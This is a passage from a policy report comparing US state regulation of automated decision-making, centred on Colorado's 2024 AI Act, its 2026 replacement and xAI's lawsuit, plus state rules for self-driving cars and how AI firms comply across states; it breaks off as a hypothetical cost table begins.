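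Maroney's bill was the main model for Colorado's, which became law. The Connecticut Senate passed Maroney's bill in 2024, but Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto and the House never voted on it. The same thing happened in 2025, after the Senate passed a softer version by 32 to 4.

Virginia came closer when its legislature passed Maldonado's bill in February 2025. The bill also split duties between developers and deployers and required reasonable care and impact assessments. It was narrower than Colorado's act because it covered only systems specifically intended to make consequential decisions autonomously or to be a substantial factor in them. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it that March, arguing that existing laws already protected consumers, that a rigid framework could not keep up with the technology, and that the burden would fall hardest on small firms without large legal departments.

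Capriglione's first Texas bill also followed Colorado's model. In March 2025 he replaced it with one that dropped the duty of care and the impact assessments for private companies, and that version became law. Within a year of Colorado's signing, broad bills had failed in Connecticut, Virginia and Texas, and in each state a governor or business groups had objected to the cost. Opposition came from both parties, as Lamont is a Democrat and Youngkin a Republican.

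### Two years of delay

Polis signed the act with reservations. Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* reports that he urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect. In his signing letter, he objected that the act regulated the results of AI use regardless of intent, whereas discrimination law usually focuses on intentional conduct. He also warned that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation.

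The first deadline was February 1, 2026. Rodriguez introduced a bill to revise the act in the spring of 2025, but it died within days. In an August special session, negotiators disagreed over how much liability developers should share with their customers, and the legislature only postponed the deadline to June 30, 2026.

Polis then turned to a working group of businesses and consumer advocates, which published a new framework in March 2026. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes notices after adverse decisions, records kept for three years, and rules from the attorney general to fill in the details. The law that Polis signed two months later includes all three.

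### xAI's lawsuit and the federal government

On April 9, 2026, xAI, the company founded by Elon Musk that makes the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists claims under the First Amendment, the commerce clause, the due process clause and the equal protection clause. xAI argued that the act would force developers to give up objective truth-seeking and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the company also called key provisions unconstitutionally vague. xAI had already sued California over a law requiring disclosures about training data, and a district court had refused to block that law.

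The Justice Department joined the Colorado case on April 24. National Law Review describes this as the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's December 2025 executive order. The department argued that the act violated equal protection. The act required deployers to monitor their systems' results for disparities between groups, and the department argued that fear of liability would lead deployers that found disparities to adjust their systems to even out the results. In the department's view, the state would thereby be pressing private companies to treat people differently by race or sex, although no court had found any discrimination. The department also challenged an exemption for efforts to increase diversity.

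The argument overstates parts of the text. Colorado's duty concerned unlawful discrimination, and a company could meet it by taking reasonable care without equalizing anything. The exemption covered systems used solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants, or solely for a company's self-testing, but not systems used to choose among the people in the pool. The worry about incentives is reasonable, though, because a cautious company might well adjust its scores if that were cheaper than defending them, as some employers have done in response to older discrimination law. No court has ruled on the question.

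Weiser did not oppose the federal government's entry into the case and agreed to a pause. On April 27 the magistrate judge ordered him not to begin any enforcement or investigation until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's expected request for a preliminary injunction. The order also covers any replacement law the legislature enacted in the same session.

The replacement does not repeal the 2024 act until January 1, 2027, so on a literal reading the old duties began on June 30, 2026 and apply until the end of the year. This made the pause more important than lawmakers may have expected. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) reports that Attorney General Weiser confirmed he would not enforce those duties. Since only the attorney general could enforce the act, companies have had little reason to comply.

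### The two acts compared

Rodriguez introduced the replacement on May 1, four days after the court's order. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the bill passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14. The House vote on the original act in 2024 was closer, at 41 to 22. The table draws on the texts of both acts, including the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

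| Provision | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | AI that infers from its input how to generate outputs | ADMT: technology that processes personal data and computes output used to make, guide or assist a decision about a person |
| Role in the decision | "Substantial factor": assists the decision and could alter the outcome | "Materially influences": more than a trivial factor, and affects the outcome |
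| Decisions covered | Education, jobs, finance, government services, health care, housing, insurance, legal services | The same without legal services; housing means buying or leasing a home in Colorado |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None of its own; existing discrimination laws still apply |
| Deployer's internal duties | Risk program, yearly impact assessment, yearly review | Records kept for three years |
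| Notice before a decision | Yes, with the system's purpose and a contact | Yes; a prominent public notice or link is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | The principal reasons, the AI's contribution, and the type and source of data | The decision and the software's role, within 30 days; on request, the tool's name, version and developer, and the categories and sources of data |
| Correcting wrong data | Yes | Yes |
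| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, to the extent commercially reasonable |
| Reports of discrimination to the state | Within 90 days | None |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation; the right to fix ends in 2030 |
| Discrimination lawsuits under other laws | No rule on dividing fault | Courts divide fault between developer and deployer; contracts cannot shift it |

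Law firms disagree about how much Colorado scaled back its AI law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) calls the new act significantly narrower. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) calls it "far from a deregulatory measure." Goodwin notes that the new act removes exemptions for banks and credit unions, and argues that its "materially influence" standard may be a lower threshold than the old act's "substantial factor."

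The second point looks doubtful. The 2024 act defined a "substantial" factor broadly, as one that assisted in a decision and was capable of altering it. The 2026 act requires that the output actually affect the outcome, which is harder to show. Goodwin is right that the new act covers more types of software, because the technology no longer has to infer anything.

The staffing firm from the discussion of definitions, whose recruiter reads only the top twenty résumés, shows the difference between the two acts. It was unclear whether the 2024 act covered the firm's fixed formula. Under the 2026 act the formula is plainly ADMT, because it computes scores from personal data, and it materially influences the decision, because nobody reads the other résumés. The new act excludes spreadsheets that require human analysis and do not use machine learning, so the firm might try to avoid the act by moving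 the formula into a spreadsheet. It would then have to show that the spreadsheet requires human analysis, which would be hard when nobody reads the résumés below the top twenty.

The firm's duties would be lighter under the 2026 act, though. The 2024 act would have required it to check each year whether the formula discriminated, although a firm with fewer than 50 employees could often have avoided this. The 2026 act has no exemption for small businesses. It requires the firm to post a notice and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, to explain the decision and the formula's part in it. An applicant whose degree was missing from the data can have the error corrected and ask for a person to reconsider. The reviewer must have the authority to change the result, look at the primary evidence, and not simply defer to the score.

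Goodwin thinks many companies will keep testing for bias even though the act no longer requires it. A developer can be liable in a discrimination suit if a customer used its tool as intended, and the new act voids contract terms that would make one party pay for the other's share of the fault. Developers and their customers therefore both have a reason to keep evidence that they were careful. This is plausible for large vendors with lawyers, but less likely for a small employer, who may never have thought of a résumé formula as a legal risk. The prediction also depends on rejected applicants suing over discrimination they may have no way to detect.

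### What consumer and civil rights groups lost

Civil rights groups wanted companies to test their systems because a rejected applicant sees only one result and usually cannot detect discrimination that shows up across thousands. The model bill described earlier, from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, proposed evaluations before and after a company puts a system into use. The 2024 act was weaker because companies could assess themselves, but it did require them to look for discrimination across many decisions.

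When Polis signed the replacement, Senate President James Coleman described applying for a job as Rashad and hearing nothing, then applying two weeks later as James and getting it. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) quotes Coleman as saying that technology should not discriminate that way. If software had rejected his first application, the 2026 act would let him find out that the employer had used it, what categories of data it processed, and who made it, and he could ask for a person to review the decision. The act would not require anyone to check whether the software rejected other people with similar names.

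The 2026 act also requires less explanation than the 2024 act. The Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) argued that people who are denied housing or a job deserve to know what criteria went into the decision. The 2024 act would have entitled them to the principal reasons. The 2026 act gives the principal factors behind the software's output to the human reviewer but does not expressly give them to the applicant.

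Consumer groups have since concentrated on the rules that will implement the act. In October 2026 EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked the attorney general to strengthen them. The groups also had gains to defend, including a definition for the right to human review that a company cannot satisfy by having an employee click "approve." Enforcement may be a bigger problem for them than the text. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

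### Where the rules and the lawsuit stand

The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) published draft rules on August 11, released a revised draft on October 6, and took comments until October 26, the day of the public hearing. The act requires the attorney general to adopt the rules on explanations and human review by January 1, 2027, the day companies must begin to comply.

Much of the act's reach depends on these rules. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that the August draft offered two competing tests for which tools the law covers, and that the choice between them would decide whether those include some of the most common recruiting software. The draft also set out what an employer must tell a rejected applicant and who is qualified to review a decision. According to Byte Back, it extended duties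 to midstream developers, the companies between a system's original maker and the business that uses it.

Business groups think the draft goes too far. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw pointed out that this offer does not bind later decisions. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar requests from technology and banking groups.

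The lawsuit has barely moved. The court's order gave xAI 28 days after "final adoption of rulemaking" under the 2024 act or its replacement to file its motion. Davis Wright Tremaine read the deadline as running from the replacement's enactment, which would have put it at June 11. xAI filed nothing then, and by mid-November the docket showed no motion and no objection from the other side about a missed deadline. The parties evidently think the 28 days start with the final rules.

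This could delay enforcement well into 2027. If the attorney general adopted the rules on December 15, 2026, xAI would have until January 12 to file. If the judge then ruled on March 31, the attorney general could act only on violations after April 14, and could never act on earlier violations unless the court changed its order. The order does not cover what happens if xAI never files.

xAI's case is also weaker against the new act, which contains neither the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination nor the diversity exemption. The company would have to amend its complaint to attack notices and documentation, and courts have often upheld requirements that businesses disclose facts about their products. It might not even be covered. The new act excludes general chatbots if nobody markets them for consequential decisions and a usage policy forbids such use, so xAI could probably keep Grok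 outside it with a paragraph in its terms of service.

### Why Colorado retreated

The official explanation is compliance cost. Polis complained in 2024 about a "complex compliance regime," according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and Youngkin gave much the same reason in Virginia. Impact assessments and risk programs cost money, particularly for an employer that bought one tool from a vendor. But nobody measured the costs under the 2024 act, because the state never enforced it. Business groups are now asking for more time to comply with the replacement, even though it dropped the most expensive duties, so their objections are poor evidence of how burdensome any particular version is.

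Lobbying had a visible effect, starting before the first act passed. Hall & Evans' *2024 End of Session Report CO Property Casualty Insurance* (2024) reported to clients that the firm and other insurance lobbyists had succeeded in exempting most of their industry. They had a reasonable argument, since Colorado had passed a separate law on insurers' algorithms in 2021. By December 2024, BSA (2024), a software industry group, had produced a marked-up copy of the act, which is now on the legislature's website. As with the privacy laws, such records are better evidence of access than of influence. The industry also did not get everything it wanted, because the final text voids contract terms that vendors generally want.

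Federal pressure came too late to be the original cause of the act's replacement. Polis asked for changes in May 2024, under President Biden, and the legislature postponed the act in August 2025, before the executive order. The working group published its framework in March 2026, about three weeks before xAI sued. The lawsuit probably made the outcome certain, because with the old act frozen and the June deadline approaching, nobody had much to gain from defending it. Federal objections to the discrimination provisions continued after the act was replaced. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a July federal proposal still singled out the Colorado act, two months after Polis had signed its replacement.

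Drafting faults are the best-documented explanation. The legislature passed the original act in 28 days, and the House had it for only the last five. The act covered lending decisions but exempted many of the banks that make them, which Goodwin says created significant ambiguity. Polis asked for fixes the month he signed it. Rodriguez told CBS News that it "was pretty aggressive" and that he may have been "a little bit ahead of" his time. However, lawmakers can usually fix such faults without giving up the main duty, and they tried to in 2025. They failed because developers and deployers could not agree on who should bear the liability.

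The failures elsewhere suggest that the duty itself was the main obstacle. Connecticut and Virginia had different drafts, and Virginia's was narrower, but governors stopped both before any federal campaign against state AI laws began. Cost and industry opposition were common to all of these states. Colorado's drafting problems gave opponents two extra years to organize, and the lawsuit then hastened the act's replacement.

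### How other states regulate automated decisions

California's privacy agency finished its rules in September 2025. Companies must comply with the parts on automated decisions from January 1, 2027, the same day Colorado's rules start. Illinois, Texas and Utah have taken different approaches.

| State rule | What triggers it | Notice | Explanation | Human review | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
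| Colorado, 2026 act | Software materially influences a consequential decision | Yes | The software's role; data categories on request | Yes, if commercially reasonable | Left to existing law |
| California, privacy rules | Software replaces or substantially replaces a human in a significant decision | Yes | Yes, on request, including the software's logic | Opt-out, which a company can often replace with a human appeal | Left mostly to existing law; companies must assess privacy risks |
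| Illinois, employment law in force since January 2026 | An employer uses AI in hiring, promotion, firing and similar decisions | Yes | No | No | Bans uses with a discriminatory effect |
| Texas, act in force since January 2026 | A person develops or deploys AI for certain banned purposes | Government agencies and health care providers only | No | No | Bans only intentional discrimination |
| Utah, 2024 act as amended in 2025 | A business uses generative AI to deal with consumers | If the consumer asks; licensed professionals must volunteer it in high-risk cases | No | No | Left to existing law |

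All five states require notice, but the notices cover different things. In Utah people learn that they are talking to a machine, and in Illinois that an employer uses AI in its decisions. Only Colorado and California also require an explanation and a way to reach a human. Minnesota's privacy law gives people a somewhat similar right to question the results of profiling.

The Colorado and California rules differ more than the table may suggest. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls their thresholds "vastly different" in *A view from DC*. If the staffing firm's recruiter read every résumé, the firm would probably fall outside California's rules but not Colorado's. California's rules also apply only to businesses covered by its privacy law, which exempts many small firms. But California includes a right to opt out and a duty to assess risks, both of which Colorado's new act lacks. A company that complies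 with one state's rules therefore still has to do more to comply with the other's.

State laws on AI discrimination differ more than they did in 2024. A hiring tool that unintentionally disadvantages older applicants can violate Illinois's law but not Texas's, which requires intent and provides that a disparate impact alone does not show it. Illinois also lets individuals bring claims under its Human Rights Act, while only the attorney general can enforce the Texas and Colorado acts. New York City has required bias audits of some hiring tools since 2023, but no state has adopted that requirement for employers generally.

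Some new laws require notices in particular situations. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has required employers to disclose in official layoff notices whether AI was involved. The state's broader bill had failed twice, but notice requirements are easier to pass because they are inexpensive and familiar. Goodwin compares Colorado's new system to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, under which lenders have long had to tell people when a credit report contributed to a rejection. Colorado accepts a lender's federal notice if it also meets the state's requirements.

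Bills across the country adopted the terms "developer," "deployer" and "consequential decision" from Colorado's 2024 act, and the replacement keeps all three. No other state enacted the act's central duty. States are more likely to copy the replacement, just as more of them followed Virginia's milder privacy law than California's, but they have had little chance to do so. Most legislatures had finished or nearly finished their regular sessions when Polis signed it, so 2027 will be the first real test of whether it spreads.

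## Self-driving cars: states that compete and companies that move

Governors Polis and Youngkin both worried that strict AI rules would hold back innovation in their states. A related fear is that companies will move to states with weaker rules, and that other states will then weaken theirs to compete. Self-driving cars are a good test of this fear, because some states openly competed for test programs and Uber publicly left California for Arizona.

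### Who regulates the car and who regulates the driver

American road safety law treats the vehicle and the driver separately. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets minimum safety standards for new vehicles, such as how well their brakes must work. States license drivers, register vehicles, require insurance and write traffic law. Self-driving cars don't fit this division well because the software is part of the vehicle and also drives it.

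NHTSA has issued only voluntary guidance on automated driving, which does not override state rules as a federal standard would. Its 2016 policy proposed a model for state rules. Its 2017 policy listed 12 safety elements that companies could cover in a self-assessment, which they did not have to submit or have approved. In 2019 the NTSB, the federal board that investigates major transportation accidents, found that this guidance included little on how developers could achieve its goals. NHTSA was still revising its vehicle standards in 2026, and Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that it sent a proposed rule to the White House for review that May.

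Under a 2012 law, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wrote testing rules that took effect in 2014. To test self-driving cars, a company needed a permit, insurance and trained test drivers. It had to report crashes and, every year, its "disengagements," the occasions when a safety driver took over because the technology failed or something else went wrong. A second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, issues permits for carrying passengers.

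Arizona relied on an executive order that Governor Doug Ducey issued in August 2015. It let companies test and operate automated vehicles with or without a person inside. Its only condition on automated driving was that someone, in the car or elsewhere, be able to direct the vehicle if necessary. Companies did not have to apply to the state.

Texas passed a law in 2017 that barred cities from regulating self-driving vehicles and set only a few conditions, such as insurance and a recording device. When Austin residents complained in 2023 about driverless cars blocking traffic, the city could collect the complaints but not restrict the cars.

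To examine how far the states had diverged by 2023, Mallinson and colleagues sorted laws from the NCSL database into six topics: commercial use, insurance and liability, licensing and registration, operators, testing, and the privacy of vehicle data. They found that 18 states had authorized testing on public roads, but only five had laws on the privacy of the data that vehicles collect. Laws on the same topic also differed. New York required test operators to hold a driver's license for the type of vehicle, while Georgia exempted people using an engaged automated system from needing any license. Northeastern states were generally cautious, and southern states such as Texas and Florida were more permissive.

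The study describes the laws but does not measure what the differences cost companies. Some of the provisions it counts have little to do with self-driving cars, such as changes to Indiana's fuel taxes and a Connecticut official's right to enter private property to fix unsafe transit conditions. The totals are a better guide to how many states had acted than to how strict their laws were. A state with no testing law might still have allowed testing, because ordinary traffic law rarely requires a human driver.

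### Uber's move to Arizona

Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco on December 14, 2016, without a California permit. About twenty other companies held one, but Uber argued that it didn't need one because a person sat behind the wheel and monitored the car. A week later the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 of its cars. *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit* (Somerville and Sage, 2016) reports that Uber trucked the cars to Arizona the next day. Arizona did not require a special permit. *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona* (Associated Press, 2016) quotes Governor Ducey, who called California's rules "over-regulation" and said, "California may not want you, but we do."

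Uber got a California permit in March 2017 and resumed testing in San Francisco, but Arizona became the center of its self-driving program. By early 2018, Arizona had about half of Uber's 200 self-driving cars and hundreds of its staff, according to Schwartz (2018), in *Arizona governor suspends Uber's ability to test self-driving cars*.

On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. The NTSB found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to wait a second before responding, and it never braked hard. The safety operator had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds. A few months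 earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars.

The NTSB said the Arizona transportation department's "insufficient oversight" of testing contributed to the crash. Since September 2016, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, though in 33 of these another vehicle hit Uber's. Arizona had not collected any safety information from the companies testing there, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. A permit system like California's would have given Arizona officials crash reports and some information about how Uber trained its operators, but it would not have fixed the software, and Uber held a California permit at the time.

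Less than three weeks before the crash, Ducey had issued a second order. Companies testing with nobody in the car had to state in writing that the vehicle met federal standards or had an exemption, could stop safely if its system failed, and was properly registered and insured. The state had no process for checking these statements, and Uber did not have to file one because its cars carried an operator.

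On March 26 Ducey suspended Uber's testing in the state. Uber had already stopped its tests everywhere, and Fortune (2018) reported in May that the company was ending its Arizona program and planned to resume in Pittsburgh. Uber resumed testing there in December, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour, with two people in each car. Ducey ordered the creation of a research institute to advise the state on policy, but Arizona did not extend the suspension to other companies or introduce permits. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* recommends that Arizona and other states require an application before testing.

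### Texas adds a permit and California admits trucks

Tesla moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2021 and launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. InsideEVs reports that the service began in a small area of the city with safety monitors in the cars. The Texas legislature had just passed SB 2807, which requires state authorization for commercial driverless vehicles. Several Democratic legislators asked Tesla to wait until the law took effect that September, but the company went ahead. The requirement became enforceable only on May 28, 2026, after two state agencies finished their rules.

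Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* describes a much lighter process than California's. A company states in writing that its vehicles are insured and registered, and that they can obey traffic law, record data and reach a safe stop if the system fails. It also confirms that it has given the state police a plan for dealing with emergency crews. It pays no fee and does not have to complete test miles or renew the authorization. The department can restrict or suspend an authorization, but says it is unlikely to act unless a vehicle has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to.

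Texas now has a public record of who operates driverless cars. Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026) reports that Tesla had registered 42 vehicles and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had registered 577. Quartz (2026) also lists Avride with 317, Nuro with 47 and Zoox with 35. The state also began taking public complaints online, according to the Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

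California revised its rules at almost the same time. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that companies could for the first time apply to test and operate heavy driverless trucks. The rules became stricter in other respects. Police can now send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law, and companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct any cars already there to leave within two minutes.

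The table compares the two states' rules in 2026 with the requirements in Arizona's 2018 order.

| Subject | California | Texas | Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for commercial driverless cars | State permits | State authorization | Written statement to the state |
| Testing required first | 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then 50,000 without | None | None |
| Evidence of safety | A structured safety case covering vehicle, software and operations | The company's own statements | The company's own statement |
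| Regular reporting | Miles driven, crashes, system failures, stalled cars, hard braking | A current list of vehicles | None |
| Grounds for state action | Public safety; the state can limit fleet size, area, speed or weather | Danger to the public, usually serious injury | Not specified in the order |

Both large states now require advance approval and a plan for emergency crews, and both have a way to withdraw permission. Texas defines the covered vehicles using the SAE J3016 standard. The two states have converged on the form of regulation but still differ widely in how much a company must prove.

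Nevada has also kept a permit system. Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) reports that in August the state authorized paid driverless rides in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. Tesla may run up to 5,000 cars there in its first year, over a hundred times as many as it had registered in Texas in May. Waymo and Aviari may each run up to 1,000.

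### Did companies choose the weakest rules?

In a race to the bottom, companies can test wherever they like and bring jobs with them, so a state that drops a requirement attracts business from states that keep it. Those states then drop their own requirements to win the business back, until all of them have weaker rules than they wanted. Ducey's invitation to Uber fits the first part of this pattern. Mallinson and colleagues describe how a company can also develop its product in a state with favorable rules and then press other states to adopt them. They note that this can produce a race to the top as well as to the bottom.

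The rival argument is that companies also want rules that give the public confidence. Passengers won't ride in a driverless car they don't trust, and one careless company can damage the whole industry's reputation. After the Tempe crash, Toyota suspended its tests on American roads, although its cars were not involved. A permit can help careful companies distinguish themselves from careless ones. Mallinson and colleagues cite research showing that young, entrepreneurial firms view regulation more favorably than mature ones, because it gives them some control over the business environment. That research only partly supports the rival argument, since a company might use its influence to get weak rules.

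Testing grew in California despite its stricter rules, which suggests that companies did not mainly choose states with weak rules. Arizona may have gained some testing at first. Waymo's test mileage in California fell by more than 40 percent in 2017, while the company was expanding around Phoenix. But total test mileage in California then rose from about 500,000 miles to over 2 million in the next reporting period, according to CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicles Permit Holders Report More Than 2 Million Test Miles* (2019).

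California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) shows that test miles in California fell from over 9 million to about 4.5 million in the year to November 2024. One reason was that the state had suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. The total was back above 9 million the following year, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). These figures understate activity in California because companies do not have to include miles driven in commercial service.

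The same comparison isn't possible for states with lighter rules, because they did not require companies to report test miles. Even fleet sizes outside California were analysts' estimates before Texas opened its register, according to Vital City's *Methodology*. The best recent comparison uses Bloomberg's figures for Waymo, republished in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and 900 in Los Angeles, out of at least 3,800 nationwide. California, the state with the strictest permit rules, therefore had over half of the country's largest robotaxi fleet. Phoenix had more than 500 cars, and the Texas cities together had more than 450.

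These figures do not prove that strict rules attract companies. California is Waymo's home state and a large, wealthy market, and Arizona has more Waymo cars per resident. Arizona has also gained jobs, including hundreds at a 239,000-square-foot plant in Mesa that equips Waymo's cars (Waymo, *Scaling our fleet through US manufacturing*, 2025). The pattern could change quickly. Waymo plans to grow its fleet fivefold in little more than a year (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026), and its service has expanded to 14 cities, most of them outside California (Waymo, *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa*, 2026).

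Tesla fits the race-to-the-bottom argument better. *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* (Goytia, 2026) reports that the company again logged no autonomous test miles in California in 2025, so it lacked the record it needed for a driverless permit. It expanded in states with lighter rules instead, adding Tampa and Orlando in July 2026, according to Electrek. But weak rules did not produce a large service. Before the Austin launch, Elon Musk predicted about 1,000 cars within a few months. Texas had almost no requirements until May 2026, and Tesla still had only 42 cars there, so something other than regulation was limiting its growth.

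Trucks provide the strongest evidence that rules can push companies to other states. California barred heavy driverless vehicles until April 2026, and the trucking company Aurora began commercial driverless deliveries in Texas in 2025. Companies accepted California's conditions on cars, but they had to take driverless trucks elsewhere. California may have admitted trucks partly in response to this competition, though it requires ten times as many test miles for them as for cars.

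The record does not show a race to the bottom. California did not abandon its permits when Uber left, and Texas added requirements after years of attracting companies without them. Strict enforcement in California also affected states with lighter rules. Within days of its suspension there, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, including in Texas and Arizona. These cases fit Gilardi's broader finding that competition between governments seldom pushes standards down everywhere. But the evidence comes from a handful of companies, and Arizona kept its light rules even after a death.

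### The federal bills that failed

In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act and a Senate committee approved a similar bill, the AV START Act. Both would have stopped states from regulating the design, construction or performance of self-driving vehicles, but left states in charge of licensing, registration and traffic law. They would also have raised the number of vehicles a manufacturer could sell under an exemption from federal safety standards. The existing limit of 2,500 a year makes it hard to sell large numbers of cars without steering wheels or pedals. Several Democratic senators held up the Senate bill over safety concerns, and the Tempe crash strengthened their position. Both bills expired at the end of 2018.

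R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* argues that this failure led to deaths, because self-driving cars are safer than human drivers and a national law would have put more of them on the road sooner. The institute, which favors limited regulation, wants Congress to avoid the same mistake with AI by barring states from regulating how companies develop models. Safety groups, unions, trial lawyers and insurers opposed the 2017 bills, partly because the bills would have weakened state authority before a federal standard existed to replace it.

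The argument about lost lives depends on how much the bills would have changed. R Street itself says the bills would have left states free to regulate road safety mostly as before, and several states already welcomed the technology. Arizona had imposed almost no restrictions since 2015, but Waymo did not open its driverless service to the general public around Phoenix until 2020. The technology was therefore probably a greater obstacle than the law in those years, though a national rule might have helped companies expand later.

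House members proposed a new SELF DRIVE Act in early 2026. Like the 2017 version, it would raise the exemption limit and override state rules on vehicle performance. R Street reports that the bill has already met resistance from the same opponents. Congress has failed to pass a general law for nine years, so the states still decide when a company may operate.

### Why moving does not take an AI developer outside state law

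Uber could escape California's permit rule by trucking 16 cars out of the state, because a state's driving rules apply only on its own roads. An AI developer cannot escape a state's law this way if people there use its model over the internet. If the developer moves its office from San Francisco to Austin, Californians can still use the model, so California's law still applies.

The computing and revenue thresholds in the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws do not depend on where a company has its headquarters or data centers. The version of New York's act that legislators passed in June 2025 explicitly covered models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state. A developer with offices in Texas that trained its model in Tennessee would still have to report incidents to California if it offered the model there. To avoid a state's law, the developer would have to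 stop serving customers there.

The Constitution limits this reach. A state's courts can hold a company to the state's law only if the company has a connection to the state, and selling to residents usually provides one. A connection would be harder to show for a developer that uses a powerful model only internally and has no staff or customers in the state, and no court has decided whether a frontier AI law could apply to it.

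Moving could still weaken one protection, California's whistleblower rules for AI workers. The rules are in the state's labor code, which generally protects people who work in California. A safety researcher whose job moved to Texas might therefore lose that protection, although the company would still have to publish its safety framework.

Laws on automated decisions apply based on where a company does business or where the affected person is. Colorado's 2024 act applied to developers and deployers doing business in the state, wherever the software was written. An employer could avoid the act by not hiring in Colorado, but that would usually cost more than complying. xAI sued to block the act because being based outside Colorado did not exempt it.

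AI companies have nevertheless raised the prospect of leaving California. In August 2024, OpenAI warned in a letter opposing SB 1047 that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Bloomberg reported that the company had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty about regulation. Senator Wiener replied that the bill applied to companies doing business in California, so moving would not exempt them. In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving the state because of resistance to the company's restructuring, not because of an AI law. OpenAI said it had no plans to move, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said it would stay.

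Musk announced in July 2024 that he would move the headquarters of two of his other companies, SpaceX and X, from California to Texas, citing a state law on schools and gender identity. A month later he supported SB 1047. When Newsom signed SB 53, no large developer announced that it would leave California.

A threat to leave can still influence legislators, because the state would lose jobs and tax revenue even though its law would continue to apply. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. States also offer tax breaks to attract data centers. Texas and Utah run programs that let AI companies test products with relief from some state rules, but a company in Utah's program would still have to follow California's rules. Uber could avoid California's permit system by moving its self-driving cars to Arizona, but an AI developer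 can't avoid California's rules by moving to another state.

This makes a race to the bottom less likely for AI than for cars, but it also removes a restraint on strict states. If California sets a bad rule for self-driving cars, companies can operate elsewhere and the harm falls mostly on Californians. A bad rule on how developers build or test their models could affect users in every state, most of whom cannot vote in California.

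## One national product, separate versions or withdrawal: how companies comply

An AI developer that cannot avoid a state's law by moving its office can respond in three ways. It can use one product or procedure that meets the strictest state's rule everywhere (strictest-common-standard compliance), build a separate version for the strict state, or stop offering the product there. A company that applies a strict rule nationwide gives people in other states protections that their legislatures never passed.

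### Comparing the costs

Suppose a company offers an app in five states, and one of them passes a strict privacy rule. Following the rule in the other four as well would cost $4 million a year in each, or $16 million in total, mostly in lost advertising income. Running a separate version for the strict state would cost $10 million, including engineering and testing. Leaving that state would cost $30 million a year, which is what the company earns there after paying to comply. The separate version costs the least, so the company builds it.

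The table changes one number at a time. All the figures are invented, in millions of dollars a year.

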